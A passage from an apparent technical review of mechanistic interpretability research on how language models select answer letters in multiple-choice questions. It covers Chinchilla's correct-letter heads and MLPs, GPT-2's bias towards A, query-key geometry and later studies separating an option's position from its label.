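Subtracting the mean over the four labels gives the net effect from position $j$. Unlike value-weighted attention, the net effect depends on the vector's direction. A correct-letter head should get most of its net effect from the correct label. If it attends to that label but gets most of its net effect from the final tokens, its category is wrong or incomplete.

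The proposed function of a head needs an intervention, and the right one depends on the category:

| Claimed category | Experiment | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | Take the head's query from a prompt with another answer | Attention stays on the old label |
| Uniform | Make the attention to the labels exactly equal | The net effect disappears, so small preferences were doing the work |
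| Single letter | Change the correct answer and keep the labels | Attention to the favoured letter rises only when that letter is correct |
| Amplification | Replace the correct letter heads' outputs in the head's input | Its contribution to the letters does not change |
| Content gatherer | Patch its output into the correct letter heads' queries | Their attention does not move |

These experiments matter because an attention pattern shows where a head reads but not why. Anthropic researchers ran into this problem with their attribution graphs, which map how one internal feature influences another. They report on the Transformer Circuits Thread that their early graphs left out the reasons for attention, which in many cases kept them from understanding the crux of how a model did a task.

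It also helps to look at the head on ordinary text, because a head that looks like a specialist in answer letters on MMLU could have a broader function, such as matching items in any list. Anthropic's researchers describe a similar case on the Transformer Circuits Thread (2026), where they present HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention patterns. One head that at first seemed to be a standard induction head, matching repeated words, also matched rhymes. Its strongest attention went from the word "gleam", which had not appeared earlier in the text, to the line break after "dream". They found other heads that match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

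## What the MLP layers contribute

Although an MLP at the final position cannot access the options directly, 13 of Chinchilla's 45 output nodes are MLPs. MLPs have no attention patterns to classify them by, so Lieberum and colleagues looked at how each MLP's effect changes with the correct letter. MLPs also matter at the label positions, which a later section covers.

### Thirteen MLPs, letter by letter

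Most of the 13 MLPs are highly specialised, each adding a lot to the correct label's logit when the answer is one or two particular letters. For other letters, the same MLP adds little, or even lowers the correct label's logit relative to the other labels. This pattern is clearer after subtracting the mean logit of the four labels than after subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary.

Specialised parts can still add up to a correct answer. Here are the net effects of three invented MLPs:

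| MLP | A correct | B correct | C correct | D correct | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Q | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Together | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | |

None of the three handles every letter, but together they favour the correct one each time.

This works only if the MLPs' outputs depend on the answer. An MLP that always pushes B also looks specialised, but its net effects for the four letters sum to zero, as with any fixed preference. The same is true of a group of such MLPs, since fixed preferences add up to another fixed preference. A sum clearly above zero in the last column therefore shows that a component's output varies with the answer. The 13 MLPs were selected for their high average net effect, so most of them probably pass this check, unless the 128 prompts had an uneven mix of correct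 letters.

Lieberum and colleagues suggested superposition as an explanation for the single letter heads, and wondered whether it could also explain the uneven effects here. Neurons in several layers would together represent each feature while also helping to represent others, so each layer's MLP would show only part of the computation.

They left the question open because they treated each MLP as one node, which doesn't show what its individual neurons do. A layer with one strong neuron for B and none for A would look just as uneven, without any superposition. That neuron alone would track whether B is the answer. With superposition across layers, one could read whether B is the answer only from many neurons in several layers together.

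### The comparison with Olmo

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe a different division of labour between attention and MLPs in Olmo 7B Instruct. They projected each layer's attention output and MLP output onto the label tokens, using HellaSwag questions that the model answered correctly. The MLP outputs, including the one at layer 29 discussed earlier, raise all four labels by nearly the same amount. The attention outputs of layers 26, 27 and 29 separate the correct label from the rest. Olmo's MLPs have about twice as many parameters per layer as its attention (135 million against 67 million), so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why the MLPs barely separate the labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead suggest that attention separates them because it has access to the rest of the prompt.

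Much of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from how the researchers measured the effects. The Chinchilla ranking centres on the four labels, so it leaves out MLPs that raise them all equally. It includes only the 13 of 80 MLPs that best separate the labels, whereas the Olmo plots include every layer.

The Olmo plots also show raw logits, so an MLP that adds 10 to every label and a further 0.3 to the correct one would appear not to favour any label, although only the 0.3 affects the choice between them. Averaging over the letters can also hide specialisation. Wiegreffe and colleagues found similar patterns for all four letters, which is some evidence against strong specialisation in Olmo. However, those patterns come from the residual stream after each layer, which combines contributions from the MLPs and attention.

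The two studies also use different units. The Olmo study compares one MLP with all 32 heads of a layer together, while the Chinchilla ranking counts each head separately. The 32 heads and 13 MLPs on the Chinchilla list therefore don't show which type contributes more in total. The studies differ in model size, questions and prompts too (three solved examples for Olmo, none for Chinchilla).

So the results are compatible, but Olmo may still have no letter-specific MLPs. Computing the net effect of each of its MLPs separately for each correct letter would show whether it has any, and the model and code are public.

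### From a layer to its neurons

The additive split that separates a model into components also works inside an MLP. Let $\alpha_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$ and $u_n$ the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The MLP's output and the neuron's contribution to the four label logits are

$$m = \sum_n \alpha_n u_n, \qquad \Delta^{(n)} = \frac{\alpha_n}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U^{ABCD}\, u_n$$

The vector $u_n$ is fixed once training ends, and the prompt changes only $\alpha_n$, so a single neuron always writes along the same direction. A whole MLP can still promote B on one question and C on the next by activating different neurons. Multiplying $u_n$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens a neuron's direction promotes, without running the model.

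Take two neurons that add 0.5 to the logit of B per unit of activation and nothing to the other labels:

| Neuron | Activation when B is correct | Activation otherwise | Net effect when B is correct | Net effect otherwise | Average over the four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the answer | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.125 | 0.28 |
| Always active | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first neuron has the same profile as a typical MLP on the Chinchilla list, so one strong neuron could make a whole layer look specialised. The second neuron has a fixed bias towards B, so it would drop out of the ranking even though it could cause many wrong answers.

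### GPT-2's preference for A

Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for neurons of this second kind. They tested the four sizes of GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, with two to five options and no solved examples, using only questions where A was wrong. The models often chose A, from 17% of the time for GPT-2 XL on logic puzzles to 100% for GPT-2 Large on two datasets.

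To find the source of the preference for A, they compared how much each layer's MLP added to the logits of A and the correct letter. The preference was concentrated in a few late layers. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but not by enough to cancel what earlier layers had added. In the layers responsible for the preference, they ranked neurons by $|\alpha_n|\,\lVert u_n \rVert$, took the top ten, and kept those that favoured A over the correct letter by more than 4 logits.

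One neuron in GPT-2 Small met this test on every dataset. The tokens it promotes most include "The", "This", "A" and "There", all with a leading space. This suggests that the bias towards the label A comes partly from a general tendency to promote words that start sentences, including the article "A". The neuron found in GPT-2 Large promotes "A" more specifically.

They then edited the neuron's output vector, which they call a value vector (unrelated to the value vectors in attention). With $w_k$ for the unembedding vector of letter $k$ and $y$ for the correct letter, the edit is

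$$u_n' = u_n - w_A + 8\,w_y$$

These results are for ARC, a set of four-option science questions. The edit was tested on questions where the model had wrongly chosen A, so accuracy started at zero.

| Model | Chose A when it was wrong | Edited neuron (layers count from 0) | Accuracy after the edit, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 54.6% | Layer 9, neuron 1853 | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 91.6% | Layer 20, neuron 3713 | 60.4% |
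| GPT-2 Large | 97.6% | Layer 34, neuron 1541 | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.9% | Layer 44, neuron 4967 | 90.8% |

These accuracies are hard to accept as reported. The formula removes one unit of A but adds eight units of the correct letter, so if the edit were made separately for each question, it would supply the answer. Li and Gao state that the held-out results did not use the correct answers. But a fixed edit promotes the same mixture of letters on every question, and the correct answers here were spread almost evenly over B, C and D. To reach 100%, the rest of GPT-2 Small would have to pick the correct one of those three letters every time, yet the model scores close to chance even on questions that contain their own answer. A cleaner test of the bias would subtract $w_A$ and add nothing.

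The experiment does show that changing one vector out of many thousands can stop the model from answering A. Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that the gaps between the labels' logits were small early in Olmo's training. If the gaps in GPT-2 are also small, a small edit could change which letter the model outputs.

The edit also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 31.2 to 33.5 in GPT-2 Small and from 19.1 to 20.1 in GPT-2 XL. Li and Gao tried editing attention heads too, swapping the attention on A with the attention on the correct label. In one head of GPT-2 Medium, this fixed 91% of the held-out two-option questions but only 22% of those from ARC, and it did almost nothing in XL. They conclude that MLPs matter more than heads for this bias.

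### Label bias in newer models

GPT-2, released in 2019, mostly fails at symbol binding. Newer models have biases too, but not always towards A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models were biased against D. Since D always came last, the test could not show whether the bias was against the letter or the position.

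Listing the labels in reverse, from D to A, helps separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used this method on models that answer questions about images. On easy questions, the models chose each letter about as often as it was correct, but on hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured C in the normal order but D when D came first, so the effects of letter and position interacted. If language models behave the same way, the easy topics in the Chinchilla study would have revealed little about the components that cause label bias.

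*SCOPE* (2025) measures a model's preference for particular positions by giving it many prompts with no meaningful content. Running logit attribution on such prompts could help identify biased neurons, because the prompts have no correct answer.

Models can also be biased by the whole set of labels. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, changed only the labels and saw accuracy vary by about 10 points on average. On one reading-comprehension test, Mistral 7B scored 80% with A to D but 54% with i to iv. For Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered accuracy by 13 points on that test but by less than 2 on MMLU. They traced the effect in Llama 2 7B to a few heads, mostly in layers 15 to 25, and accuracy rose slightly when they zeroed those heads' outputs. But they patched only attention heads, so MLPs could contribute to this bias too.

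One experiment considered whether a late MLP changes the answer. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 48% when a statement of harmful intent came before the question. The heads themselves often attended to the wrong option, rather than fetching the correct letter and having a later component, such as the final MLP, switch it. This is a special case, but it shows that a wrong letter need not come from an MLP.

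### Classifying MLPs as finely as heads

For a neuron, the counterpart of an attention plot would combine two measurements: the labels that its direction promotes, and its activation for each correct letter. These would give categories like the following:

| Direction promotes | Activation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| One label | High only when that label is correct | Supports the chosen letter |
| One label | Similar for every answer | Label bias |
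| All labels equally | High on multiple-choice prompts | Makes the model answer with a letter |

Changing the labels would test these categories further. If the second option's label changes from B to Z, a neuron that promotes B cannot promote Z, because its output direction is fixed. If it still activates, it is responding to the answer's position rather than its letter. Patching in the neuron's activation from another prompt would then show whether it affects the answer.

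The 13 MLPs contain about 430,000 neurons, or 33,000 per layer, based on Kramár and colleagues' count for Chinchilla. That is few enough for attribution but too many to inspect by hand. If the model uses superposition, single neurons may also have no clear role.

Transcoders are meant to help with this. A transcoder replaces an MLP and is trained to reproduce its output from a small number of active features. Each feature has a fixed output direction, as a neuron does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes a feature's direct effect on a logit by holding the attention patterns fixed, and adds separate nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of several later MLPs. If a computation is spread over layers, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected, a single cross-layer feature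 might capture it.

Applications to multiple choice are at an early stage. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) discuss a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the team's earlier transcoder-based graph, features they label "say B" were active at the end of the prompt and raised the logit of B. A layer with strong "say B" features and weak "say A" features would look like one of Chinchilla's specialised MLPs. But a single prompt does not establish how such features are distributed over letters and layers.

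*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies neurons on a different task, in which Qwen3-4B picks any number from a range. Changing the range changes the number it picks. One of the study's two scores multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two ranges by how strongly the neuron's direction favours the first digit of one picked number over that of the other. The same score would work for answer letters, using two prompts with different correct labels.

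## How a correct letter head selects and copies a label

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, but they studied what the queries, keys and values of the correct letter heads represent. They chose this group because its behaviour changes with the answer. They aimed to describe each head in pseudocode, referring as little as possible to the underlying matrices.

### Splitting the queries and keys

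They ran Chinchilla on 1,024 MMLU prompts. For each correct letter head, they collected the query at the final position and the keys and values at the four labels.

Some of what a key contains is the same at every label, and some of it differs. To separate the two, they computed the mean query $q_\mu$ and the mean key $k_\mu$ over the whole dataset, and wrote each query and key as the mean plus a deviation:

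$$q = q_\mu + q_\delta, \qquad k_j = k_\mu + k_{\delta,j}$$

The attention score of label $j$ then has four terms:

$$q \cdot k_j = q_\mu \cdot k_\mu + q_\delta \cdot k_\mu + q_\mu \cdot k_{\delta,j} + q_\delta \cdot k_{\delta,j}$$

| Term | Differs between the labels of one prompt? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mean query · mean key | No | Raise attention to all labels on every prompt |
| Query deviation · mean key | No | Raise or lower attention to all labels on a particular prompt |
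| Mean query · key deviation | Yes | Favour a fixed letter, or find the correct label if the keys already mark it |
| Query deviation · key deviation | Yes | Match the query to one particular label |

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same term to all four labels' scores does not change how the head divides its attention among them. It can change how much attention the labels get compared with the rest of the prompt. Because the heads attend almost only to labels, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the mean query separates labels from other tokens in this way.

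The product of the mean query and the key deviation could identify the correct label only if the keys contained the answer, as they would in the method described earlier, where each label records whether the correct option has already appeared. The researchers averaged each term separately over 256 prompts for each correct letter. In every correct letter head, only the product of the two deviations identified the correct label. The selection therefore depends on a part of the query that changes with the answer, and earlier heads such as L24 H18 supply that part.

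### Three directions out of 128

A query or key in Chinchilla has 128 numbers, and the deviations could in principle vary in 128 independent directions. To see how many the heads use, Lieberum and colleagues applied singular value decomposition (SVD). They combined the query and key deviations of a head into one matrix $M$, with a row for each vector, and factored it:

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, sorted by how much of the variation in the data each one captures. If $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th entry on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, direction $i$ captures a share $\sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ of the total.

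Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance in the queries and keys, depending on the head, and further directions added much less. For the values, the researchers ran a separate SVD without subtracting the mean, and three directions captured 80% to 90%. Some of that share may come from the mean itself, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

The number of directions is three partly because there are four labels. Every prompt contributes one key for each letter, so the average key deviations for A, B, C and D must sum to zero, and four vectors that sum to zero span at most three dimensions. If the keys for each letter were nearly identical across prompts, three directions would capture almost all the variance in any head's keys. Testing whether the head still works without the other 125 directions is more informative.

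Let $V_3$ contain the first three columns of $V$. The simplified query keeps the mean and only the part of the deviation that lies along these directions:

$$\hat{q} = q_\mu + V_3 V_3^\top q_\delta$$

The simplified keys have the same form. Lieberum and colleagues first replaced the queries, keys and values of the correct letter heads with their simplified versions and measured the heads' direct effects, which hardly changed. They then tested the total effect:

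1. Run the model on a source prompt with a different correct letter, and take each head's query at the final position and its keys at the labels.
2. Simplify these vectors to three directions.
3. Substitute them for the corresponding vectors in the original prompt and compute the new attention pattern.
4. Use this pattern at the final position only, and leave the values as they were.

They left the rest of the prompt alone because the three directions came only from the labels and the final position, and might not describe the heads' behaviour elsewhere.

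The simplified attention shifted the answer towards the source prompt's letter as much as the full attention did. Both shifts were smaller than the shift from patching all 45 output nodes, because the other nodes still wrote the original letter. So the discarded directions, which hold 20% to 35% of the variance, make no noticeable difference to which label the heads select on these prompts.

### The tetrahedron

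Lieberum and colleagues plotted the keys of L40 H62 along the three directions and found four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries also clustered by correct letter, but were much more spread out than the keys. When B was correct, for example, the queries pointed in roughly the same direction as the keys for B.

A small example shows how this arrangement selects a label. Let the key deviations be

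$$A = (1,1,1), \quad B = (1,-1,-1), \quad C = (-1,1,-1), \quad D = (-1,-1,1)$$

These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The dot product of each corner with itself is 3, and with any other corner is −1. Suppose B is correct, so the query deviation points along B. We ignore the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$ and all tokens other than the labels.

| Query | Score of B | Score of each other label | Attention to B | Attention to each other label |
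|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times B$ | 3 | −1 | 95% | 2% |
| $0.3 \times B$ | 0.9 | −0.3 | 53% | 16% |

Both queries point in exactly the right direction, and B gets the most attention each time. But the shorter query leaves almost half the attention on wrong labels, and the head copies their letters too. If full attention to a label adds 10 to its letter's logit, the net effect on B is 7.0 with the long query and 2.8 with the short one.

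Short keys weaken the head in the same way, because the score is proportional to the key's length as well as the query's. If the query and the keys all shrink to 55% of their normal length, the scores fall to about 30% of normal, and attention to B is again about 53%.

The example also helps explain why the queries are spread out. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys are the same whichever option is correct, and that the queries vary because the model is sometimes unsure. A query halfway between B and C is $(0,0,-1)$, which gives scores of 1 for B and C and −1 for A and D. The head would then give 44% of its attention to each of B and C and raise the logits of both letters.

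Chinchilla's heads are less regular than this. In a regular tetrahedron, any two corners are equally far apart, but in every correct letter head, the clusters for at least two letters overlapped significantly when the researchers compared the average directions of the queries and keys. A single head may confuse some pairs of letters, which could be one reason the model uses several heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* found a similar geometry in the vectors that heads in newer models write.

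### Copying the letter

Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the values the head copies from the selected label encode which token the label is. The simplified values worked for A to D but poorly for other labels. This makes sense if the values represent particular letters, because directions that distinguish A, B, C and D need not distinguish O, E, B and P. The researchers therefore kept the full values whenever they tested the attention with other labels.

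The heads may also be able to copy only some labels. The combined matrix that turns the residual stream at a label into the head's output has rank 128, far too low to treat every token in a large vocabulary independently. During training, this capacity may have gone to the letters that appear most often as labels. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the heads may be unable to raise the logits of some other labels at all, but they did not test this.

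### Does the head count items or recognise letters?

In all 1,024 prompts, the labels appeared in the order A, B, C, D, so the four clusters could stand for letters or for places in the list. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the queries and keys encode "Nth item in a list". On this account, the query for Mercury in the astronomy question would encode "second item" and would match the key at the second label, whatever its symbol.

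To test this, they changed the prompts and repeated the attention experiment. They kept the three directions they had found with the ordinary prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different separators | Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No prelude | Opening line about the topic removed | No significant difference |
| Random letters | O, E, B, P | Simplified attention recovers a third to a half of the loss |
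| Random letters in alphabetical order | M, N, O, P | Queries and keys match the original clusters less strongly than with A to D |
| Numbers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Model answers poorly, and the heads do not seem to contribute |

The changes to the separators and the prelude show that the three directions don't depend on the exact format. But these changes are weak tests of the "Nth item" reading, because the labels are still A to D in the usual order, so a head that responded only to the letter B would also pass.

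Random letters are a better test of whether the three directions encode letters or places. If the directions encoded only the letters A to D, they should be useless for O, E, B and P, and if they encoded only places, they should work as well as before. The partial recovery suggests a mixture. Lieberum and colleagues also suggest that the directions may encode places but work best for familiar lists. Chinchilla probably saw many lists labelled A, B, C, D in training and very few labelled X, P, B, G.

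Alphabetical order is probably not all that matters, because M, N, O and P are also in order but matched the original clusters less well than A to D did.

The researchers also compared the new queries and keys with the original clusters. With the labels O, E, B and P, for example, they compared the key at E with the original average key for B, since both labels are second in their lists. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was usually very high for the keys and mostly above 0.6 for the queries.

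The bigger difference was in length. Measured along the original directions, the deviations were shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. In the tetrahedron example, a query of 0.3 times the normal length still points to the right label, but attention to that label drops from 95% to 53%. Unfamiliar labels could therefore weaken a head without making it choose the wrong item.

Short deviations cannot fully explain the failure on numbers. In an informal check, Lieberum and colleagues found that the values at the number labels seemed intact but the heads barely attended to them. If the deviations shrank to zero, the four labels would have equal scores and split their total attention evenly. But all four get almost none, so the heads must be attending to other tokens. This suggests that the mean query, which normally separates labels from other tokens, also fails to match the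 numbers. The changed format of the number prompts might be partly responsible.

Models that answer questions about images show a related pattern. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies a group of heads that attend strongly to the option labels and seem to copy them. In its comparison of label sets on two datasets, the sets that gave higher accuracy also gave these heads a larger attention margin, meaning that the heads attended more decisively. This is only a correlation, and a model that is surer of its answer for some other reason might also attend more decisively.

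### The pseudocode and its limits

Lieberum and colleagues summarise a correct letter head in a short piece of pseudocode. In words, it does the following at the final position:

1. Read the item number of each position from the residual stream (the keys).
2. Read the number of the correct item from the residual stream at the final position (the query).
3. Find the position whose item number best matches the correct one.
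4. Read the identity of the token at that position (the values).
5. Increase the logit of that token (the output matrix).

In the astronomy question, label A has item number 1 and label B has item number 2. The query contains the number 2, so the head selects B, reads the letter there and raises the logit of B.

The researchers stress that the names in the pseudocode are only approximately correct. For example, "item number" depends partly on the symbols, because the same position in the list produces a weaker vector when its label is unfamiliar.

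The step that finds the best match hides this problem because it picks the position with the highest score and ignores the margin. In the tetrahedron example, the pseudocode gives the same result for queries of length 1 and 0.3, because B has the highest score in both cases. The real head divides its attention according to the scores, so it favors B much more strongly with the longer query.

Lieberum and colleagues expect such details to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. Suppose the keys for 1 and 2 point in the same directions as those for A and B but have only 0.3 times their length, while the keys for C and D are normal. With a full-length query, the head behaves differently depending on which option is correct:

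| Correct label | Score of the correct label | Scores of the others | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.3, −1, −1 | 62% |
| C | 3 | −0.3, −0.3, −1 | 92% |

A head like this would favour the familiar labels, even though the pseudocode treats all four alike. Someone who relied on the pseudocode to predict the model's mistakes would miss this bias.

The pseudocode is still useful for describing the head's part in the larger circuit. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that code can work for a coarse account of how a circuit fits together, but that a detailed analysis probably has to keep the linear algebra.

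### Later tests of place and letter

The Chinchilla experiments never shuffled the labels A to D among themselves. Doing so would have separated position from letter while keeping the symbols familiar. For example, one could take the head's query from an ordinary prompt where B is correct and insert it into a prompt with the options labeled B, A, D, C. The head should attend to A, the second label, if the query encodes position, and to B if the query encodes the letter.

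In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues made this kind of distinction in the residual stream rather than in particular heads. They hypothesized that a model first computes the place of the correct option and then looks up the label at that place. To test this, they used the pairs of prompts described earlier, in which the place and the letter can change independently, and counted how often transferring only the place gave the answer their hypothesis predicted.

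They used several methods to isolate the place within the residual stream. The simplest transfers the whole vector. Another finds its principal components, much like the SVD in the Chinchilla study, and learns which of them to transfer. The most successful, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a set of directions for which the transfer has the predicted effect. For the place, they allowed it 16 directions. These are the results at the best layer:

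| Questions and model | Whole vector | Principal components | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 81% | 93% |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Science (ARC Easy), Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 81% | 88% |
| Science (ARC Easy), Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 83% | 84% |

In Gemma, the correct option's place in the list could be isolated at its label in the middle layers and then at the final position. This is good evidence that these models represent an option's place separately from its letter, as the "Nth item" reading requires.

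DAS searches for directions that fit a hypothesis, so it may find some that produce the predicted answer under intervention but play little part in the model's normal computation. Lieberum and colleagues had wanted to avoid this problem. SVD is less likely to find such directions because it uses only the variation in the data, but it is more likely to miss a real feature that varies little. Transferring the whole vector involves no such search, so its scores of 68% to 99% make it less likely that the place variable is an artifact of DAS.

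All these methods also assume that an option's place is represented by linear directions. Arad and colleagues report that methods able to use non-linear transformations brought substantial improvements in the 2025 competition based on *MIB*. They report this for the tasks as a whole, so it does not show that an option's place in particular has a non-linear form. But it does mean that a three-dimensional subspace may not fully capture such a variable.

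Wong and colleagues plotted the residual stream at each label in the colour questions along its first two principal components. With the usual labels, the points formed a cluster for each option. They then permuted the labels, leaving the rest of the list unchanged, and repeated the analysis.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the arrangement mostly followed the order of the list, so this model fits the "Nth item" reading better than Qwen3 8B does. In Qwen3 8B, permuting the labels changed the arrangement substantially, which suggests that the model mixes an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet. This looks more like Chinchilla, whose heads seem to use both place and letter.

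The first option was separate from the others in both models, even with permuted labels. Wong and colleagues suggest that there may be no "Nth item" signal yet when a model reads the first label, because the list has only one item. Another possible reason is that later labels, unlike the first, can record whether an earlier option was correct. Within the clusters for later labels, the points separated by whether the previous option was correct, most clearly in the middle layers.

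These plots are less direct evidence than an intervention because they show the directions in which the residual stream varies most, and an attention head may compute its keys from other directions. Wong and colleagues also treat them as exploratory.

### Longer lists

Counting may work less well in lists longer than four options. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models retrieve related items from sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" when asked who loves pie. A model could find the answer by its position, since Ann is in the second pair. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

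They designed prompts for which different retrieval methods would give different answers, then transferred the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on a group's position when the group was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of its other answers there came from positions close to the correct one, so the model seemed to encode position only roughly.

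To make up for this, the models used two other methods. One finds the answer through the item paired with it, such as finding Ann through "pie". The other uses a pointer directly to the answer token, and the model must have computed that pointer earlier. When the answer comes before its paired item, as Ann comes before "pie", the causal mask rules out the first method. Multiple-choice prompts have the same order, with each label before its content. If models treat options like these pairs, they could find a label by its position or by a direct pointer to the letter, but not by searching the labels for the content.

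Such a pointer might explain part of the Chinchilla result. A pointer to E or O would probably need directions other than those that distinguish A, B, C and D. Simplifying the attention to the original three directions would then remove the pointer and leave only the place, which is consistent with the partial recovery with random letters. Nobody has tested this in Chinchilla. A new SVD on prompts with many different labels could show whether the place and the letter occupy separate directions in the queries and keys.

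## What tells the output heads which option is correct

A correct letter head relies on earlier components to put the item number of the correct option into its query at the final position and the identity of each label into its value vector at that label. A researcher can find these components by repeating the search one step earlier, with the head's query, keys or values in place of the logits.

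### Stepping back from a head to its inputs

For the queries of the correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues used the path patching described earlier to measure how each earlier node changes where these heads attend. They singled out the nodes in the top 0.5% by how much they raised attention to the correct label. One can then look at where those nodes attend and search for their inputs in the same way. Six heads had the strongest effects:

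| Heads | Where they attend from the final position | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| L19 H51, L24 H18, L26 H20 | The last tokens of the correct option's content | Content gatherers, which bring information about that option to the final position |
| L26 H32, L32 H26, L35 H56 | The last two tokens of the prompt | Clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers wrote |

The patching shows that the outputs of these six heads can redirect the correct letter heads. Their roles are inferred from attention plots.

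The content gatherers sometimes split their attention between the last tokens of two options, which Lieberum and colleagues take as a sign of the model's uncertainty about the answer. These splits could produce the in-between queries described in the previous section.

The information that a content gatherer carries is less certain. "Mercury" comes after label B, so the residual stream at that token can hold the option's place in the list and its letter as well as its meaning. The correct letter heads match on something like an item number, so the useful information is probably the option's place in the list, but no experiment on Chinchilla isolated it.

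Finding the gatherers leaves open how they pick out the correct content from four candidates. The model could evaluate each option as it reads it and store the result at the option's tokens, so that the gatherer only has to find a positive result. Alternatively, the gatherer's query could encode what the question asks for, and "Mercury" could match that query. Lieberum and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that the query is a compressed version of the question and that the model summarises each option independently, but they call this speculation.

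### The MLPs at the label positions

The values have a different source. To find it, Lieberum and colleagues asked what a correct letter head would write if it gave all its attention to one label. Let $x_j^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at label $j$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside the normalisation of the head's input, the effect on the four label logits is

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U^{ABCD}\, W_O W_V\, x_j^{(\ell)}$$

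Subtracting the mean over the four labels shows how strongly the head would favour label $j$ itself. The difference grows steadily with depth, so the model keeps strengthening the signal for "this token is B" as it processes the label.

The stream is a sum, so the same formula gives the contribution of each earlier head and MLP. Almost all of the total contribution comes from MLPs, mostly after layer 15, though the first attention layer may be an exception. The MLPs contribute about the same amount whichever option is correct. This makes sense because they identify the option's label, which doesn't depend on whether that option is correct.

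The MLPs that matter also differ between correct letter heads, so the heads don't all read a label's identity from the same directions. The embedding of "B" already identifies the token, so the MLPs may convert this embedding into forms that particular heads can copy.

Lieberum and colleagues call these "symbol binding MLPs", but the name is misleading if symbol binding means connecting an option's content with its label, because at label B the model hasn't yet processed the content, "Mercury". "Label-identity MLPs" is a better description.

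The evidence for the different links in this circuit varies a lot:

| Link | Evidence in Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| Content gatherers to the queries of correct letter heads | Tested by path patching |
| The three heads that read the last tokens to the same queries | Tested by path patching |
| Content gatherers to those three heads | Proposed from attention patterns |
| Label-identity MLPs to the values of correct letter heads | Calculated from their outputs, without an intervention |
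| Label-identity MLPs to the keys of correct letter heads | Left as an open question |
| Correct letter heads to the logits | Direct effects, supported by patching their attention |
| Correct letter heads to amplification heads | Proposed |
| The question to the queries of content gatherers | Speculation |

Lieberum and colleagues also left open how the model gathers an option's meaning into that option's last token, and whether the single letter heads and the uniform heads get their values from the same MLPs.

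### Judging each option while reading it

Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the first way of finding the correct content, in which the model stores a judgement at each option. Kamath and colleagues looked for a correct-answer feature, a direction in the residual stream that is active at an option's tokens when that option is correct. Their example was the World War II question, with 1945 as option B, for which the team's earlier graph couldn't explain why heads attended to that option. They had a hypothesis with four steps:

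1. The model copies "B" forward to the tokens of "1945".
2. A correct-answer feature becomes active at those tokens.
3. A head at the final position has a query that matches this feature, so it attends to "1945" and copies "B" from there.
4. The copied "B" leads later heads to attend to label B itself.

The first and third steps resemble the induction-like method that Lieberum and colleagues rejected for Chinchilla's output heads. The fourth would explain why output heads could still attend to the labels in a model that uses this method.

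To see what drives a head's attention, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a small number of features plus an error. If the query position has features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the key position has features $g_j$ with activations $b_j$, the attention score is

$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

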